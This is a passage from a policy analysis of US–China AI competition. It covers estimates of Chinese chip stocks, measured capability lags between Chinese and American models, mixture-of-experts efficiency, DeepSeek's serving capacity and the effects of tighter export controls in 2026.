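Legal purchases continued because Nvidia kept designing chips that complied with the rules. When the United States banned the A100 in 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data more slowly. After a second ban in October 2023, it sold the H20 until April 2025. The H20 calculates much more slowly but has plenty of memory bandwidth.

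Smuggled and rented chips account for just over half of the total and most of the uncertainty. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged $2.6 billion smuggling plot. A companion article estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models need for training and serving, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

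Epoch AI's lower estimates, about 10% from customs records and just over 5% by owner, include fewer chips. The estimate by owner excludes both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures electrical power instead of speed and gets about 11%, which suggests that Chinese-owned chips do less work per watt.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Per H100-equivalent, its power draw and cost are both about 2.5 times those of Colossus 2 at full size.

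In a war, foreign data centres could cut off Chinese customers at once, so the most useful figure may be the one that excludes rented chips. By that count, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total. Chinese factories could add to this only slowly. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, without foreign memory, will produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, because Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte.

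### How far behind Chinese models are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, scores models much as examiners score students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the ability and difficulty values that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fits trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models and measures the gap between them in months.

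CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro lags the frontier by about eight months. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests made V4-Pro look about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's results suggest why.

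| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (unpublished) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, which hides differences between them. Questions from public tests also end up in training text, so developers can prepare a model for these tests deliberately or by accident.

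Epoch AI measures the lag between Chinese and American models differently, using its Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. No Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. That was the longest lag Epoch AI recorded between 2023 and the end of 2025; the shortest was four months and the average was seven.

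In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models had been open-weight, so this is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. CAISI's figure that spring was eight months.

Part of any such difference comes from how analysts define the lag. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, compare it with the next one below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. The first two methods overestimate or underestimate the lag, and scaling01 prefers the third, which is close to what CAISI does.

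Moonshot's Kimi K3 widened the disagreement in July 2026 over how far Chinese models trail US ones. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable in a ranking that tested website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks.

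K3 did much worse in tests of hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When given 41 known browser flaws to turn into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. These were preliminary tests of one kind of skill, but hacking is probably more important to a state at war than website design.

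User ratings show smaller differences than either kind of test. In March 2026 ratings based on users comparing answers from two models, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's best scored 1,449 (Stanford HAI, 2026). On the Elo scale used in chess, that gap means users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

Published assessments of the gap between Chinese and US models diverged in autumn 2026. In October, the state-run China Daily put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). The October figure is a difference in scores and the November one is a forecast, so neither directly updates the spring measurements. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven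 months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, which is shorter than Ahmed's upper limit.

The gap in chips can also be expressed as time. If 72% of the world's computing power was in the United States at the end of 2025, the American stock was about 14.4 million H100-equivalents, or 5.1 times China's 2.8 million. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, the United States would have passed China's level

ln 5.1 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.8 years

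earlier. China was therefore about 21 months behind in chips, or 27 without the rented ones, but only seven or eight months behind in models.

That is evidence for the weights view, but the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. A model seven months behind had half the leader's time horizon when horizons doubled every seven months, and has about a quarter now that they double every 3.6 months.

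### How Chinese laboratories save computation

Epoch AI's data include estimates of the computation used to train some models, which show how little some Chinese laboratories needed.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (United States) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (United States) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
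| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

DeepSeek's R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training computation. R1 reasons at length before it answers, which shifts some computation from training to inference. Distillation may also have helped the Chinese models. This efficiency was not unique to China, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached the same level with almost as little training computation as R1. Epoch AI describes its figure for Grok 4 as speculative.

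DeepSeek published many of its methods in 2024 and 2025. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, did much of its arithmetic in eight bits instead of 16. It also used a mixture-of-experts design, with only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights active on each token. Chinese developers have since reduced the active share further. Tech Buzz China reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights on each token, or 3.7%, compared with 5.5% for V3.

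K3 has 896 experts, which are separate blocks of weights. When a token reaches a layer of experts, the model has already turned it into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. A small component called the router uses this list to score how suitable each expert is. The 16 experts with the highest scores each calculate a new list from it, while the other 880 do nothing for that token. The layer then adds the 16 results, giving more influence to the experts with higher scores, and passes the sum on. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so the model learns which ones to use.

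Moonshot has not published how much text it used to train K3. Tech Buzz China estimates that pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming 35 trillion tokens. If K3 used all its weights for every token, training on the same text would take 27 times as many operations.

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. This tradeoff suits Huawei's chips fairly well, since Nvidia's GB300 has five times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only roughly twice its memory. However, the chips holding the experts also have to exchange data constantly, so one slow machine can delay thousands of others.

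Meituan adapted its LongCat 2.0 model to Chinese chips in a similar way. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which an average of 48 billion are active on each token. A block of 135 billion weights stores common token patterns, which the chips can look up instead of calculating. Meituan also arranged its machines in groups of up to 48 with fast internal connections, which it says made training about 30% faster.

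Tech Buzz China concluded that Meituan's account of training LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips was technically feasible, and estimated that the final run took about 33 days. The model is about as good as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is well below the frontier.

Mixture of experts makes Chinese chips usable for large models, but they still don't match Nvidia's. By the same analysis, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days, for the final run of a better model on the scale of K3, while 50,000 GB300s could do it in about five. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

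Some improvements need no new pre-training. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek released an update of its smaller V4-Flash model with the same design and size as the April version. DeepSeek says further post-training alone made the model substantially better than the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests.

Publishing these methods also gave them to American companies. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* argued in February 2025 that the chip ban had pushed DeepSeek to find savings that richer companies had not looked for, and that those companies would certainly borrow them. The chip shortage may therefore have sped up progress for everyone, without reducing the American advantage in effective compute.

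### Whether Chinese companies can serve their models at scale

In a leaked conversation with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Tech Buzz China found the comparison reasonable for inference but too generous for training, where one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten Huawei chips.

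The same analysis estimates that these 16,000 chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, DeepSeek's best model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they ran mostly the smaller V4-Flash. Judging by DeepSeek's revenue and prices, paying customers want about three to ten trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. DeepSeek could therefore meet all of this paid demand by running mostly V4-Flash, but if demand is near ten trillion, V4-Pro could serve less than half of it. V4-Flash already handles an estimated 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic, though this may be because users prefer its lower price rather than because DeepSeek is rationing V4-Pro.

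Prices don't show an obvious chip shortage, though a company can keep prices low to win customers even when chips are scarce. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, as CAISI did with V4-Pro on Nvidia chips, so a Chinese model's popularity abroad reveals little about China's own capacity.

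Revenue suggests a larger gap in the amount of work. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices account for some of this gap, so the gap in tokens is probably smaller.

By November 2026, Tencent had said its next model would be late, and Alibaba had said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace only in 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst at Counterpoint Research who blames the chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had predicted that the chip shortage would get worse because China's demand for AI computing was growing exponentially. The shortage seems to affect the amount of AI work at least as much as the quality of the best models.

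### The tighter controls of November 2026

In November 2026 the United States moved closer to cutting off China's access to foreign computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed by new rules restricting access to data centres abroad and by OpenAI and Anthropic's stronger measures against distillation. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the supply of smuggled chips came under pressure in the same month. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the use of foreign data centres, distillation and smuggled chips as tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

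Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the simulation, cutting research chips tenfold slowed progress about sixfold. On the same curve, a twofold slowdown would mean losing about three fifths of the chips. Rented chips are only 36% of ChinaTalk's national total, so Moonshot may depend on them more than most labs do, or it may be exaggerating the damage to discourage further controls.

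If the gap widens to nine months, that would mean the earlier, smaller gap depended partly on foreign chips and American models. Separating their effects would be hard because the United States restricted both at almost the same time. Published research also helped Chinese companies. Interconnects describes K3 as a success in scaling up data, algorithms and other known ingredients, which is easier when others have already shown what works.

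Even the new controls leave China better supplied than a freeze would, because its factories still make chips and Washington can relax the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

A freeze would stop the growth of the American chip stock, which has kept raising the level that Chinese laboratories have to reach. China's disadvantage would stay at roughly five to one, or eight to one without rented chips. If an attack then destroyed 90% of the chips in China, the eight-to-one disadvantage would grow to about 80 to one. China's record under export controls supports the claim that a state with an eighth to a fifth of its rival's chips can build models nearly as good, but Chinese laboratories have never had to compete at 80 to one.
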